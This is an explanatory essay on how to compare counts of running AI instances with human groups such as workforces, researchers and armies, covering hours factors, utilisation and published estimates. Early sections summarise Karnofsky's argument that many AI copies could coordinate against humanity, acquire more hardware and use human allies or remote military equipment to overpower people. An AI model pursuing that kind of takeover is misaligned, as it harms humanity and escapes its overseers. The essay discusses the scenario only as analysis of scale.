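# Which humans to compare AI workers with: the whole workforce, knowledge workers, researchers or soldiers

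## Why AI instances are counted against groups of people

A company that has trained an AI model can run many copies of it at once, each on a different task. The number of copies depends mostly on how much computing hardware the company has. People who estimate this number tend to compare it with a human group, such as a firm's staff, an army or the world's workforce, which gives readers a sense of scale that the count alone lacks. Writers can also make the same number seem large or small by choosing a different group, since 10 million copies would far outnumber one company's researchers but equal only a small fraction of the world's workers.

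A clear early example is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published on the blog Cold Takes in 2022. Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could still overpower humanity, simply because there could be so many of them. He assumed that the systems would coordinate against humans and left the question of why they might do so for later posts, so his argument was about numbers and resources.

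Karnofsky imagined a human-level AI arriving around 2036 as a single system able to do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains it already owns enough hardware to run an enormous number of copies. He assumed that training would take 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, a computer's individual arithmetic steps) and that running one copy would take 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or roughly 317 million years, which Karnofsky rounded to "about 300 million years' worth". The computation used for training could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

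Both inputs are based on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra on how much computation a human-level AI might need. Karnofsky's training run is about ten times her central estimate of what developers could afford in 2036, and his figure for the computation needed to run each copy is about a tenth of her central estimate. Changing only the second figure to her central estimate would cut the result to about 32 million copies. Karnofsky notes that using central estimates throughout would instead raise the total, because an AI that arrives later would come from a much bigger training run.

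He then compared his several hundred million copies with three groups of people. The last column below shows how large each group can be for his ratio to hold, assuming 300 million copies.

| Human group | Karnofsky's ratio | Basis he gives | Group size at 300 million copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff of Intel or Google | over 1,000 times | a link for each company, no figure | under 300,000 |
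| US armed forces, active and reserve | over 100 times | none | under 3 million |
| World's working-age population | 5–10% | 65% of 7.9 billion people, about 5 billion | about 5 billion, so 6% |

The range of 5–10% corresponds to between 250 and 500 million copies, which is what "several hundred million" has to mean here.

Karnofsky did not adjust any of the three for hours. His 300 million are calendar years of uninterrupted running, and he divided them by the number of people. A copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours, against roughly 2,000 for a full-time employee, so comparing hours would have increased the AI side's advantage by a factor of a little over four. The omission understates his case, which is the safer direction for an argument meant to alarm. He also called the total "just a starting point", since the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run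 more copies on the hardware they had.

Karnofsky's estimate is now mainly of historical interest. He had to derive his population from a hypothetical training run, for a kind of AI that did not exist. A commenter under *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on the forum LessWrong doubted that the population would be so large and checked it another way. Developers mostly train a language model on each piece of text once, so running the model with the same amount of compute used to train it produces about as much text as it was trained on, within a factor of ten. For a model trained on much of the internet, that is roughly as much writing as the internet contains. The commenter largely accepted that the population could be very large, but expected the gap between the compute needed to train a model and to run it to level off as developers ran short of new text. In Cotra's framework, the gap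 widens as models improve.

Recent estimates mostly start from hardware that companies already own. They count tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of computing power, estimates 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch AI also tried dividing OpenAI's hardware by a guess at the computing power of a human brain and got only about 100,000, so the number of AI workers is still very uncertain.

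Comparisons between numbers of AIs and numbers of people have become more common. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked readers to picture a "country of geniuses" of 50 million people appearing around 2027. According to Fortune (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, said in March he hoped that in ten years the company would have 75,000 employees working with 7.5 million AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own).

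A better reason than vividness for counting AI instances against groups of people is that some arguments about AI's effects depend partly on the ratio between the two. Much of the interest in large numbers of AI workers comes from economic theories in which the supply of labour limits growth. Epoch AI argues that the industry can double the number of AI chips in a year, while the human population can't grow that fast. If AI can fully stand in for human workers, the workforce could grow many times faster than it does today, and the economy with it. Similar arguments about research and war count researchers or fighters instead of workers. In all of these arguments, comparing AI with the wrong group undermines the conclusion.

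### The terms and the two ratios

An *AI instance* here means one continuously running session of an AI model that works on its own task. A thousand sessions of the same model on a thousand tasks are a thousand instances, even if they share a single rack of chips. The *concurrent count* is the number of instances running at the same moment, which is usually much smaller than the total number of AI agents, including idle ones. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) forecasts how many minds could be active at a given moment, and its intermediate cases range from tens of thousands to hundreds of millions by 2030. It notes that most long-lived AI entities might need to be active only occasionally, so the same hardware could support many more of them.

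The human group on the other side is the *comparison class*. The simplest way to relate the two is the *headcount ratio*:

headcount ratio = concurrent instances ÷ people in the comparison class

Huang's forecast gives a ratio of 100 (7.5 million ÷ 75,000) if all the agents run at once, which the forecast doesn't specify. Karnofsky's comparison with the working-age population gives a ratio of 0.06 (300 million ÷ 5 billion).

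The headcount ratio treats an instance and a person as one unit each, however long either of them works. The *hours ratio* drops that assumption:

hours ratio = (instances × hours each instance works) ÷ (people × hours each person works)

Both sides of the comparison have to cover the same period, usually a year. The hours ratio equals the headcount ratio multiplied by the hours worked per instance divided by the hours worked per person, so the two ratios are equal only when instances and people work the same number of hours. If each of Huang's 7.5 million agents worked one hour a day, or 365 hours a year, and each employee worked 2,000 hours a year, the headcount ratio would still be 100 but the hours ratio would be about 18. If the agents never stopped, the hours ratio would be 438.

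Neither ratio measures output. An instance that finishes a task ten times as fast as a person still counts as one instance, and an hour of its time still counts as one hour.

### When a comparison means something

Anyone can divide one number by another. For the result to tell a reader anything, four conditions have to hold.

The comparison group should fit the question. Someone who asks about economic output needs a group defined by the work it does, and someone who asks about the pace of research needs researchers. For the outcome of a conflict, the natural group is whoever would do the fighting, though Karnofsky argued that AI without bodies could recruit human allies and operate military equipment remotely. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers looks small or large depending on the group. The world's working population is about two orders of magnitude larger, so Epoch AI grants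 that the number could look like "peanuts" to someone expecting explosive growth. But it is also more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer (2.1 million) and some 700 times the roughly 10,000 people who work at frontier AI laboratories, not all of whom are researchers. Because the pace of research calls for a comparison with researchers, the size of the world's workforce is no reason to conclude that 7 million digital workers could not speed up AI research. The laboratory comparison is also much less sensitive to the uncertainty in the count. At the bottom of the interval, 400,000 digital workers would still be 40 times the laboratories' staff, but less than a fifth of the largest employer's.

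An instance also has to be able to do the work of the people it is counted against. Karnofsky assumed this when he gave his AI all the abilities of a remote worker. Without some such assumption, dividing instances by the world's working-age population is misleading, because that population includes bricklayers and nurses, whose physical work an instance on a server can't do. Epoch AI limits its count to tasks that AI can already perform, and notes that having hardware for 7 million digital workers does not mean that OpenAI could do 7 million people's jobs. Conversely, comparing Amodei's 50 million instances with 50 million ordinary citizens would understate what he had in mind, because he describes each instance as "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner.

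Scope is easier to check, but people still get it wrong. One company's AI instances should be compared with that company's staff, and the world's instances with the world's workers. Huang's forecast does this, since Nvidia's agents would work with Nvidia's employees. Dividing all the world's AI instances by Nvidia's staff would give a large but useless ratio, because most of those instances would be working for somebody else. Karnofsky's percentage of the working-age population has the opposite mismatch. It compares one developer's copies, limited to the hardware behind one training run, with people everywhere, so as a statement about the world economy it leaves out every other developer's machines. The comparison is easier to defend for his own question, which concerns a conflict, because the two sides need not be similar in kind and he wanted a lower bound.

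Finally, both sides of the comparison have to be in the same unit. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the consulting firm McKinsey had about 20,000 AI agents, up from 3,000 a year and a half before, and 40,000 employees. The 20,000 are agents that the firm possesses. Each may sit idle for a week or run as hundreds of sessions at the same time, so we can't tell from the figure how many instances McKinsey runs at once or how many hours they work. The ratio of one agent to every two employees is therefore close to meaningless, although the growth does show how many agents the firm has built.

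A subtler mismatch arises when an estimate of work is mistaken for a count of instances. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the size of the research workforce that a single AI developer could run if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. It divides the roughly 10^13 tokens that OpenAI's hardware can generate in a day by 500,000, the average number of tokens that models produced on research tasks in runs of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a factor of ten either way. The paper compares this with the thousands of researchers whom frontier companies employ, and the units match because both figures measure research work per day. The number of instances running at once would be smaller. An instance that writes 35 tokens a second without a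 break produces about 3 million tokens a day, which is six researcher-days by the same conversion, so about 3.3 million instances would do the work of the 20 million researchers. A writer who took the 20 million for instances and then multiplied it because AI does not sleep would count the long hours twice.

### The running example

To keep the focus on the human groups, all the comparisons below use the same AI count of 100 million instances running at the same time. This count is within the range of roughly 14 to 570 million sessions implied by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up most of the newest AI hardware at the end of 2025.

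The top of that range is about forty times the bottom, so a figure such as 87 million would be falsely precise, and there is no particular reason to think the midpoint is right. A round number such as 100 million is also easy to change. Both ratios are proportional to the count, so a reader who thinks 10 million is more realistic can divide every result by ten, and one who prefers Karnofsky's 300 million can multiply by three. With 100 million instances and Karnofsky's 5 billion people of working age, the headcount ratio is 2%.

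The 100 million is a worldwide count, because the chips behind the range belong to many owners in many countries, so it is best compared with worldwide groups. Comparing it with the staff of one laboratory or the army of one country requires an assumption about who controls the instances, and that assumption may matter more than the arithmetic.

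## Converting round-the-clock running into human working years

An AI instance can in principle run all day and all year, whereas people sleep, take weekends off and go on holiday. The *hours factor* is the number of hours an instance could run in a given period divided by the number of hours one person works in the same period. Multiplying a concurrent count by the hours factor converts it into *full-time equivalents* (FTEs), where one FTE is the amount of work one full-time person does in the period, whether a person or an AI does it.

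The conversion assumes that instances never stop, so it ignores the time they spend waiting. It also ignores how fast the instances work, as do the headcount and hours ratios.

### The factor for a day, a week and a year

The hours factor depends on the period. For the running example of 100 million instances, the usual choices give:

| Period | Hours an instance could run | Hours a person works | Hours factor | FTEs for 100 million instances |
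| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working day | 24 | 8 | 3 | 300 million |
| Week | 168 | 40 | 4.2 | 420 million |
| Year | 8,760 | 2,000 | 4.38 | 438 million |

The factor of 3 compares an instance with someone who works eight hours every day, including Saturday and Sunday. Allowing for weekends off multiplies this by 7/5, which gives 4.2. The yearly figure of 4.38 also allows for holidays, since it assumes a person works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, or 2,000 hours. A year has just over 52 weeks, so the two weeks off add another 4%. Nearly all of the difference between 3 and 4.38 therefore comes from weekends.

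The right factor depends on the period being compared. On a single workday, 100 million instances running around the clock work as many hours as 300 million people. Over a year, the instances work more hours than 300 million people with ordinary jobs, because they also run on weekends. Using a factor of 3 for a yearly comparison understates the instances' hours by almost a third.

Some published estimates use 3 anyway. *Counting AGIs*, a post on LessWrong, estimates how many copies of an artificial general intelligence (an AI that can do virtually anything a human professional can) its developer could run. It takes the factor of 3 from Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who reasoned that people work only eight hours a day. Davidson also suggested a factor of 2 for better motivation and 10 for speed. Together, the three factors would make each copy worth 60 people. *Counting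 AGIs* uses only the 3. It argues that the AI's odd habits, such as getting stuck in pointless lines of work, might cancel out the gain in motivation, and that its calculation from total computing power already accounts for speed.

Davidson's estimate for GPT-4 shows how much the choice of period matters. He calculated that OpenAI had enough hardware to generate about 3 million tokens a second and assumed that one person produces 10 tokens a second, which gives 300,000 copies running at once. They would do the work of 900,000 people on a working day, or about 1.3 million full-time employees over a year.

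### How many hours people really work

The figure of 2,000 hours is a convention. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes figures for the hours people actually work. It divides the total hours worked in a country in a year by the average number of people in employment, according to the World Economic Forum's *Average Work Week Hours in Different Countries* (2019). The total includes part-time work, overtime (paid or unpaid) and second jobs.

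Databoks' *Mexico, an OECD Country with the Longest Working Hours* lists the OECD's results for 2023. The last two columns below convert them into hours factors and apply those factors to the running example.

| Country | Hours per worker in 2023 | Hours factor | Workers matched by 100 million instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 1,343 | 6.52 | 652 million |
| United States | 1,799 | 4.87 | 487 million |
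| Mexico | 2,207 | 3.97 | 397 million |

Germany had the shortest hours on the list and Mexico the longest. Olson (2026), in *The countries that work the most hours produce the least per hour*, found a similar spread across 40 OECD economies, with Germany, Denmark and Norway at about 1,330 to 1,400 hours and Mexico, Colombia and Costa Rica above 2,150. Olson also found that the three countries with short hours produced roughly $98 to $134 of output per hour worked, compared with $22 to $32 in the three with long hours. So even between groups of people, output from the same number of hours can differ widely.

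A full-time job in Germany takes more than the average of 1,343 hours a year. Someone who works 40 hours a week and has eight weeks of leave and public holidays works 1,760 hours, which gives a factor of just under 5. Much of the difference comes from part-time jobs, which pull down the average. According to *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), a table from the Japan Institute for Labour Policy and Training (JILPT), countries collect the data in different ways, so the figures are suitable for following one country over time but not for comparing levels between countries in a given year. The factors for Germany and Mexico are therefore rough.

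The data in the same table are meant for comparisons over time. Average annual hours in Japan fell from 2,093 in 1985 to 1,714 in 2016, so the hours factor rose from about 4.2 to 5.1. An instance running all year would have matched almost one more Japanese worker in 2016 than in 1985, purely because people worked less.

The right figure for annual hours per worker is 2,000 if the comparison class is counted in FTEs, or the average for its members if it is counted in people with jobs, including part-timers. A million German workers work 1.343 billion hours a year, which is only about 670,000 FTEs, so dividing the instances' FTEs by the number of German workers would understate the hours ratio by a third. The same mistake would understate it by 10% in the United States and overstate it by 10% in Mexico.

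For worldwide comparisons, 2,000 hours is a reasonable choice. Working weeks in China and India, which are not OECD members, tend to be long by OECD standards, so the average for the world's workers is probably higher than for those in most rich countries. The choice also matters less than the number of AI instances assumed. The German factor is only 1.6 times the Mexican one, while published counts of AI instances differ by much more.

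### Posts and the people who fill them

A hospital that always needs one nurse at its emergency desk has to employ several nurses to fill that one post. An AI instance that never stops is equivalent to a post of this kind, so 100 million instances are equivalent to 100 million such posts rather than to a workforce of 100 million people.

If each nurse works 40 hours a week, the hospital needs at least 4.2 nurses to cover its desk around the clock. In practice it needs more, because nurses miss shifts for leave, public holidays, illness and training. If each nurse is contracted for 260 eight-hour shifts a year but misses 48, each works 212. Covering the desk all year takes 1,095 shifts, so the hospital needs about 5.2 nurses. People who plan staffing for prisons and hospitals routinely make this calculation, and call the allowance for absences a relief factor.

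By the same arithmetic, if each person works 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, an average of 23% of a workforce is working at any one time. If the workforce is 1 billion full-time employees and there are 100 million instances, as in the running example, the headcount ratio is 10%. But only about 228 million of the employees are working at an average moment, and 100 million is 44% of that. Converting the instances into 438 million FTEs and dividing by all 1 billion employees also gives 44%. Both calculations measure instances and employees in the same unit, whereas the headcount ratio compares posts with employees.

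Thomas Savery, an English inventor who was trying to sell a steam-driven pump to mine owners, made the same distinction in *The Miner's Friend* in 1702. He pointed out that a mine with two horses working at a time had to keep ten or twelve, because the horses needed rest. An engine that did the work of two horses could therefore replace ten or twelve. His hours factor was 5 to 6, so each horse worked between four and five hours a day.

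Savery had a commercial reason to prefer the larger number, but the number was fair. The owner had to feed all the horses, including those in the stable, and the extra hours were useful because water seeps into a mine at night too. James Watt's later unit, horsepower, instead measures how fast a horse works while it is working. So a ten-horsepower engine that runs day and night replaces many more than ten horses, just as 100 million instances that never stop match the hours of many more than 100 million employees.

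In 1940, the American designer Buckminster Fuller introduced the "energy slave", a unit based on a person's working year, in the magazine Fortune to show how much work machines were doing for people. He assumed that a person does 150,000 foot-pounds of physical work in an eight-hour day and works 250 days a year, which comes to 37.5 million foot-pounds. To count a country's energy slaves, he divided the useful energy it got from its machines in a year by this amount. Since 250 eight-hour days are 2,000 hours, an energy slave is in effect a full-time equivalent (FTE) for physical work.

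A motor that runs all night delivers more energy over the year, so it already counts as more energy slaves. Fuller listed the ability to work without sleep among the advantages of energy slaves, but raising their number for that reason would count the night hours twice. The same mistake is easy to make with estimates of AI workers, because some count posts, as Watt's unit does, and others count human working time, as Fuller's does.

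### Epoch AI's estimate for chips shipped through 2027

Epoch AI published Jason Li's report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* in October 2026. According to Epoch AI's research page *Economic impact of AI*, those chips could run 33–171 million concurrent agents based on the most capable models available. The running example of 100 million agents is near the middle of that range.

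*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises how the estimate works. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many AI chips will exist, because chips need this fast memory to run large models and a shortage of it limits how many manufacturers can make. Li expressed the result as a number of processors equivalent to Nvidia's GB300, then multiplied it by the number of agents that one such processor can run at once.

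That last number depends on serving benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one, though not necessarily the one Li used. The benchmark replays the steps of real coding agents on a set of chips and measures how many agents the chips can serve at once while meeting standards for a commercial service. This count of simultaneous sessions doesn't take into account the length of a working day or week.

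Li and Bye's 33–171 million agents are AI instances in the sense used above, so the figure counts posts and needs converting before anyone compares it with a number of employees. Li and Bye estimate that the agents, running nonstop, would work as many hours a week as about 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. These figures match a factor of 4.2, since 33 million × 4.2 is 139 million and 171 million × 4.2 is 718 million. The yearly factor of 4.38 would give 145 million to 749 million, a difference too small to matter in a range this wide.

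At the low end, the 33 million agents are far fewer than the 100 million knowledge workers that Li and Bye cite for the United States, but by running around the clock they could work more hours in total.

More efficient models give much larger numbers. Using benchmark results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model, Li and Bye estimate that the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once, with as many working hours as 8 billion full-time workers, again a factor of 4.2. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls the figure of nearly 2 billion agents an upper bound. That is 11 times the top of the range for frontier models and almost 60 times the bottom, so the choice of model affects the result far more than the choice of hours factor. The hours factor also can't correct for differences in ability, such as any tasks that a frontier model can do but DeepSeek V4 Pro can't.

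These figures all describe what the hardware could support. Li and Bye note that delays in building data centres could postpone the use of some chips. Developers will also use part of their hardware for training and experiments. In their revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power runs models for paying customers. Applying that share to the number of agents would leave about 7–34 million, which would work as many hours a week as 28–144 million full-time employees.

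There might not be enough demand for even that much work. Li and Bye calculate that it would bring in $2.6–5.3 trillion a year at current prices. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold annually, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Prices could fall or demand could grow faster, but the figure of 140 million to 700 million employees is better read as an upper limit on hours of work than as a forecast.

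### Counting the long hours twice

Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI looks similar but uses a different unit. Epoch AI began that calculation, published in October 2025, with the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produces in a day, which it estimated in two ways. OpenAI's hardware for running models could do about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for 10–100 trillion tokens. Separately, ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day, which suggested about 20 trillion tokens once Epoch AI allowed for message length and other companies' use of the model. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

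For the human side, Epoch AI took a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to roughly 240,000 tokens. Dividing one by the other gives:

19 trillion tokens a day ÷ 240,000 tokens per working day ≈ 80 million workers

Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 already accounts for the fact that AI does not sleep. The 19 trillion include everything the machines produce at night, while the 240,000 cover only eight hours of a person's day, so the result already contains the factor of 24/8 = 3. Multiplying it by 4.38 to get about 350 million would count the nights twice.

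OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day are about 220 million a second. Epoch AI assumes a person thinks at 8.3 tokens a second, so the hardware matches about 26 million people thinking at once. Keeping that many people working around the clock takes three eight-hour shifts, which gives the 80 million.

It is still legitimate to adjust for days worked, because Epoch AI's digital worker does eight hours of work every day of the year, whereas a full-time employee works about 250 days. Multiplying the 80 million by 365/250, or 1.46, gives about 116 million FTEs over a year. Multiplying by 4.38 instead would make the result three times too large.

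A token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a "token" of human thought, so Epoch AI made a second estimate using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for eight hours of such work. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by the eight-hour figures gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined this estimate with the 80 million to reach its median of 7 million. Both approaches divide by an eight-hour day, so the 7 million already includes the factor of 3, and multiplying it by 4.38 to get 31 million would be wrong. The 7 million is equivalent to about 10 million FTEs over a year.

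Epoch AI's figure of about 100,000, based on the computing power of the human brain, needs the opposite treatment. Epoch AI assumed that a brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day are about 1.16 × 10^20 per second, enough for 116,000 brains running at once. The calculation does not involve the length of a working day, so the result is a concurrent count. Multiplying it by 3 gives about 350,000 workers in the same unit as the 7 million, which is about 20 times as large. Comparing the two published figures directly would make the gap look about three times as large as it is.

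Multiplying the 116,000 by 3 seems better than leaving it unchanged, because current models do not have to pause for anything like sleep, but it could overstate the number of workers. People's brains are active during sleep, and some of that activity, such as consolidating memories, may be necessary for the next day's work. If an AI needed an equivalent amount of computation for every eight hours of useful work, a brain's worth of hardware running all day would produce only one working day, and the 116,000 should not be multiplied. The estimate relies on an analogy with the brain, and it is unclear how far that analogy extends.

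The table below puts these estimates into full-time working years. The factor to apply depends on what the estimate has already divided by.

| Estimate | Published figure | Human time already in the calculation | Factor to apply | FTEs over a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33–171 million | none | 4.38 | 145–749 million |
| Davidson, GPT-4, as quoted in *Counting AGIs* | 300,000 | none | 4.38 | 1.3 million |
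| Epoch AI, tokens and tasks | 7 million | eight hours a day, every day | 1.46 | 10 million |
| Epoch AI, brain | about 100,000 | none | 4.38 | about 500,000 |

A unit's name does not always show which conversion factor applies. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) describes a "digital employee" as something that can work eight hours a day, five days a week, like a human employee. On a literal reading, hardware that can run one instance all week could support 4.2 digital employees, and a count of digital employees would need no conversion to human terms.

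Other units are more ambiguous. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported that by mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research teams were using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. If an agent-workday is eight hours of running time, 3.1 of them is about 25 hours, or roughly one instance running around the clock for each researcher at work that day. If it is 24 hours, each researcher has about three such instances, which together run for more than nine human workdays. Multiplying 3.1 by 3 to convert it to human workdays would be correct only in the second case.

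## How many of the available hours are worked

The figure of 438 million FTEs for the running example assumes that all 100 million instances work every hour of the year. Real instances often stop and wait, because a person has not yet answered a question or because nobody has work for them at three in the morning. *Utilisation* is the share of the available time in which an instance is doing work. Multiplying the yearly hours factor by utilisation gives the number of full-time people whose hours one instance matches:

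FTEs per instance = 4.38 × utilisation

The result is 1 when utilisation is 2,000 ÷ 8,760, or about 23%. At lower utilisation, an instance works fewer hours in a year than a full-time employee, even though it is available for all 8,760.

| Utilisation | Hours worked in a year | FTEs per instance | FTEs for 100 million instances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 8,760 | 4.38 | 438 million |
| 50% | 4,380 | 2.19 | 219 million |
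| 23% (break-even) | 2,000 | 1 | 100 million |
| 20% | 1,752 | 0.88 | 88 million |
| 10% | 876 | 0.44 | 44 million |

The break-even point is lower where people work less. It is about 15% compared with the average German worker's 1,343 hours a year, and 25% compared with the average Mexican worker's 2,207.

Dividing the number of AI instances by the number of full-time employees implicitly assumes that each instance works 23% of the available hours, the same as a full-time employee. Karnofsky's ratios ignore hours, so they would be roughly right if his copies worked a quarter of the time.

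### What Anthropic measured

Some of the most detailed figures on how much agents work come from Anthropic, where Claude models do a large part of the work. For *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined employment records with logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars and interviews. They found that by August 2026 agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour employees worked.

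That ratio depends heavily on the study's definitions. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, sets them out. For agents, the study counts only interactive sessions, which employees start and direct themselves. When an agent passes parts of its task to subagents (further instances that it directs), the study adds up the hours of all of them. Time spent generating text or running tools counts as work, but waits of more than 30 minutes don't. For humans, the study multiplies the number of employees by 40 hours a week.

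The six-to-one figure therefore leaves out autonomous agents, which run without an employee directing them. Interactive and autonomous agents together passed employees in total hours in March 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays an article in the Guardian, gives May instead. Both dates could be right if interactive agents alone passed employees in May, but that is a guess.

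The Guardian's article also quoted researchers who questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the study, shortly before an expected stock market listing. A company that sells agents benefits from a high ratio. But leaving out autonomous agents lowers the ratio, so at least that choice doesn't help the company.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that about 80% of the time in interactive Claude sessions was spent waiting for a person. At that rate, a session left open all year would work 1,752 hours, slightly less than a full-time employee. Agents at Anthropic work more hours than employees because each employee runs several of them. At six agent hours per employee hour, a 40-hour week produces 240 agent hours, more than the 168 hours a single agent could work in a week.

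It is less clear whether the six hours include waits of under 30 minutes. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) describes the measure as agent runtime "excluding any wait longer than 30 minutes", which allows either reading. Agents did six hours of work for every employee hour if the study counts no waiting, but could have done as little as 1.2 hours if it counts the shorter waits and these make up the whole 80%.

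The ratio for Anthropic's research staff is much higher, at 19 to 1 according to Park. If all of those agent hours are work, the average researcher has 4.5 agents working at any moment of the week, including nights and weekends. If as much as 80% of the hours are waiting, the ratio drops to 3.8 to 1. OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in the same month, which is at most 9.3 agent hours per human hour. Anthropic's researchers may well have used agents more heavily, but loose definitions could account for much of the gap.

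### 30,000 agents and 3,500 employees

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, reports about 30,000 agents running at once on the company's main internal platforms. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the staff at more than 3,500, so there are a little under 9 agents per employee.

If all 30,000 agents worked without a break, they would work about 5 million hours a week. That would be 36 times the 140,000 hours that 3,500 employees work at 40 hours each. The measured ratio of 6 corresponds to 840,000 agent hours a week, or an average of 5,000 agents working at any moment.

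Dividing those 840,000 hours among 30,000 agents gives each one 28 hours a week, a utilisation of 17%, which is below the break-even point. The 17% is probably an underestimate, because the two figures are unlikely to cover the same agents. The 840,000 hours exclude autonomous agents, while the 30,000 may include them. The hours are from August and the count is from September, and the company's use of agents was growing fast. The count may also have been taken at a busy moment rather than averaged over the week.

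Even with perfect data, the ratio of agents to employees can differ from the ratio of the hours they work. A company with nine agents per employee could get less than one employee's hours from those nine, or nearly 38 employees' hours, depending on how much of the time they work.

In estimates that start from hardware, the time sessions spend waiting for a person need not reduce the total hours worked. The chips can serve other sessions in the meantime, although some memory is still needed to store the waiting ones. If sessions spend 80% of their time waiting, hardware that can run 100 million instances at once could keep roughly 500 million sessions open. At any moment, 100 million instances would still be running, for all 8,760 hours of the year.

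Interactive sessions at Anthropic are idle 80% of the time, but that doesn't justify cutting the running example to 88 million FTEs. The 100 million describes what hardware can run, and hardware is idle only when too few sessions have work to do. How often that happens depends on how demand varies over the day and the week.

### Nights, weekends and autonomous agents

People mostly want work done during working hours. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations with Claude on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Requests for help with business correspondence follow the working day, with a slight peak between 10 and 11 a.m. local time. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has less personal use overall but a similar weekly pattern. In Claude Code, requests about backend architecture and debugging are among those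 that drop most at weekends.

These are shares of conversations, so they don't measure how much hardware sits idle at night, but they do suggest why some of it would. A company that wants to serve every customer promptly needs enough chips for its busiest hour, which is more than it needs the rest of the time. Suppose demand is at its peak for 50 hours a week and a quarter of that for the other 118. Average utilisation would be 47%, and the weekly hours factor would fall from 4.2 to about 2. The running example would then match the hours of about 200 million full-time employees instead of 420 million.

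Serving customers in many time zones spreads the load over more of the day, because Europe is at work while California sleeps. This helps much less with weekends, which fall on the same days in most countries. Developers can also use quiet hours to train new models, which keeps the chips busy but doesn't increase the number of hours AI workers work.

The more often agents need a person, the more human schedules limit their hours. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, or 12% of the week. If each user ran one agent only during those hours, it would work half the hours of a full-time employee. But the 20 hours count only the user's time, and an agent may keep working after the user has gone home.

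It is becoming more common for AI agents to work for long stretches without a person. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents can now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. An engineer can therefore set a long task in the evening and keep the hardware busy overnight. The Economic Index report shows that the need for human input can vary even when the output is the same. When people use Claude's chat or its Cowork app to produce a blog post or an article, the median conversation takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth. The median Claude Code session that produces one contains a single human prompt. A session with 13 rounds can stall up to a dozen times while it waits for the user, whereas one with a single prompt can run to the end.

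But someone may still have to check the result. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, cites the study's estimate of how long employees would need to read everything their agents write in a week. At 250 words a minute, marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, finance and accounting staff 43, and engineers and researchers 424, which is two and a half times the number of hours in a week. If agents can't start the next task until a person has approved the last one, greater autonomy just moves the wait from the middle of the task to the end. Anthropic's employees partly avoid this by having agents review other agents' work, but that removes the limit only as far as the employees trust the reviews.

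High utilisation is a safer assumption for autonomous agents than for interactive ones, and it should become safer as agents manage longer tasks without help. For the world's hardware as a whole, 100% is best treated as an upper limit.

### Employees' idle time

Employees also spend some of their paid time waiting. Wilmers and colleagues assign each employee 40 hours a week, regardless of how they spend them. Those hours include breaks, slow afternoons, meetings and the work of directing agents. Meetings took up 20% more of the median employee's time than a year earlier. It would be unfair to exclude waiting from an agent's hours but not from a person's.

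If employees do active work for only 30 hours of a 40-hour week, counting only those hours would raise Anthropic's ratio from 6 to 8. A full-time employee paid for 2,000 hours a year would do 1,500 hours of active work, which would lower the break-even utilisation from 23% to 17%. Hochstein, however, calls the assumption of a 40-hour week naive, and if Anthropic's employees work 60 hours, the ratio falls to 4.

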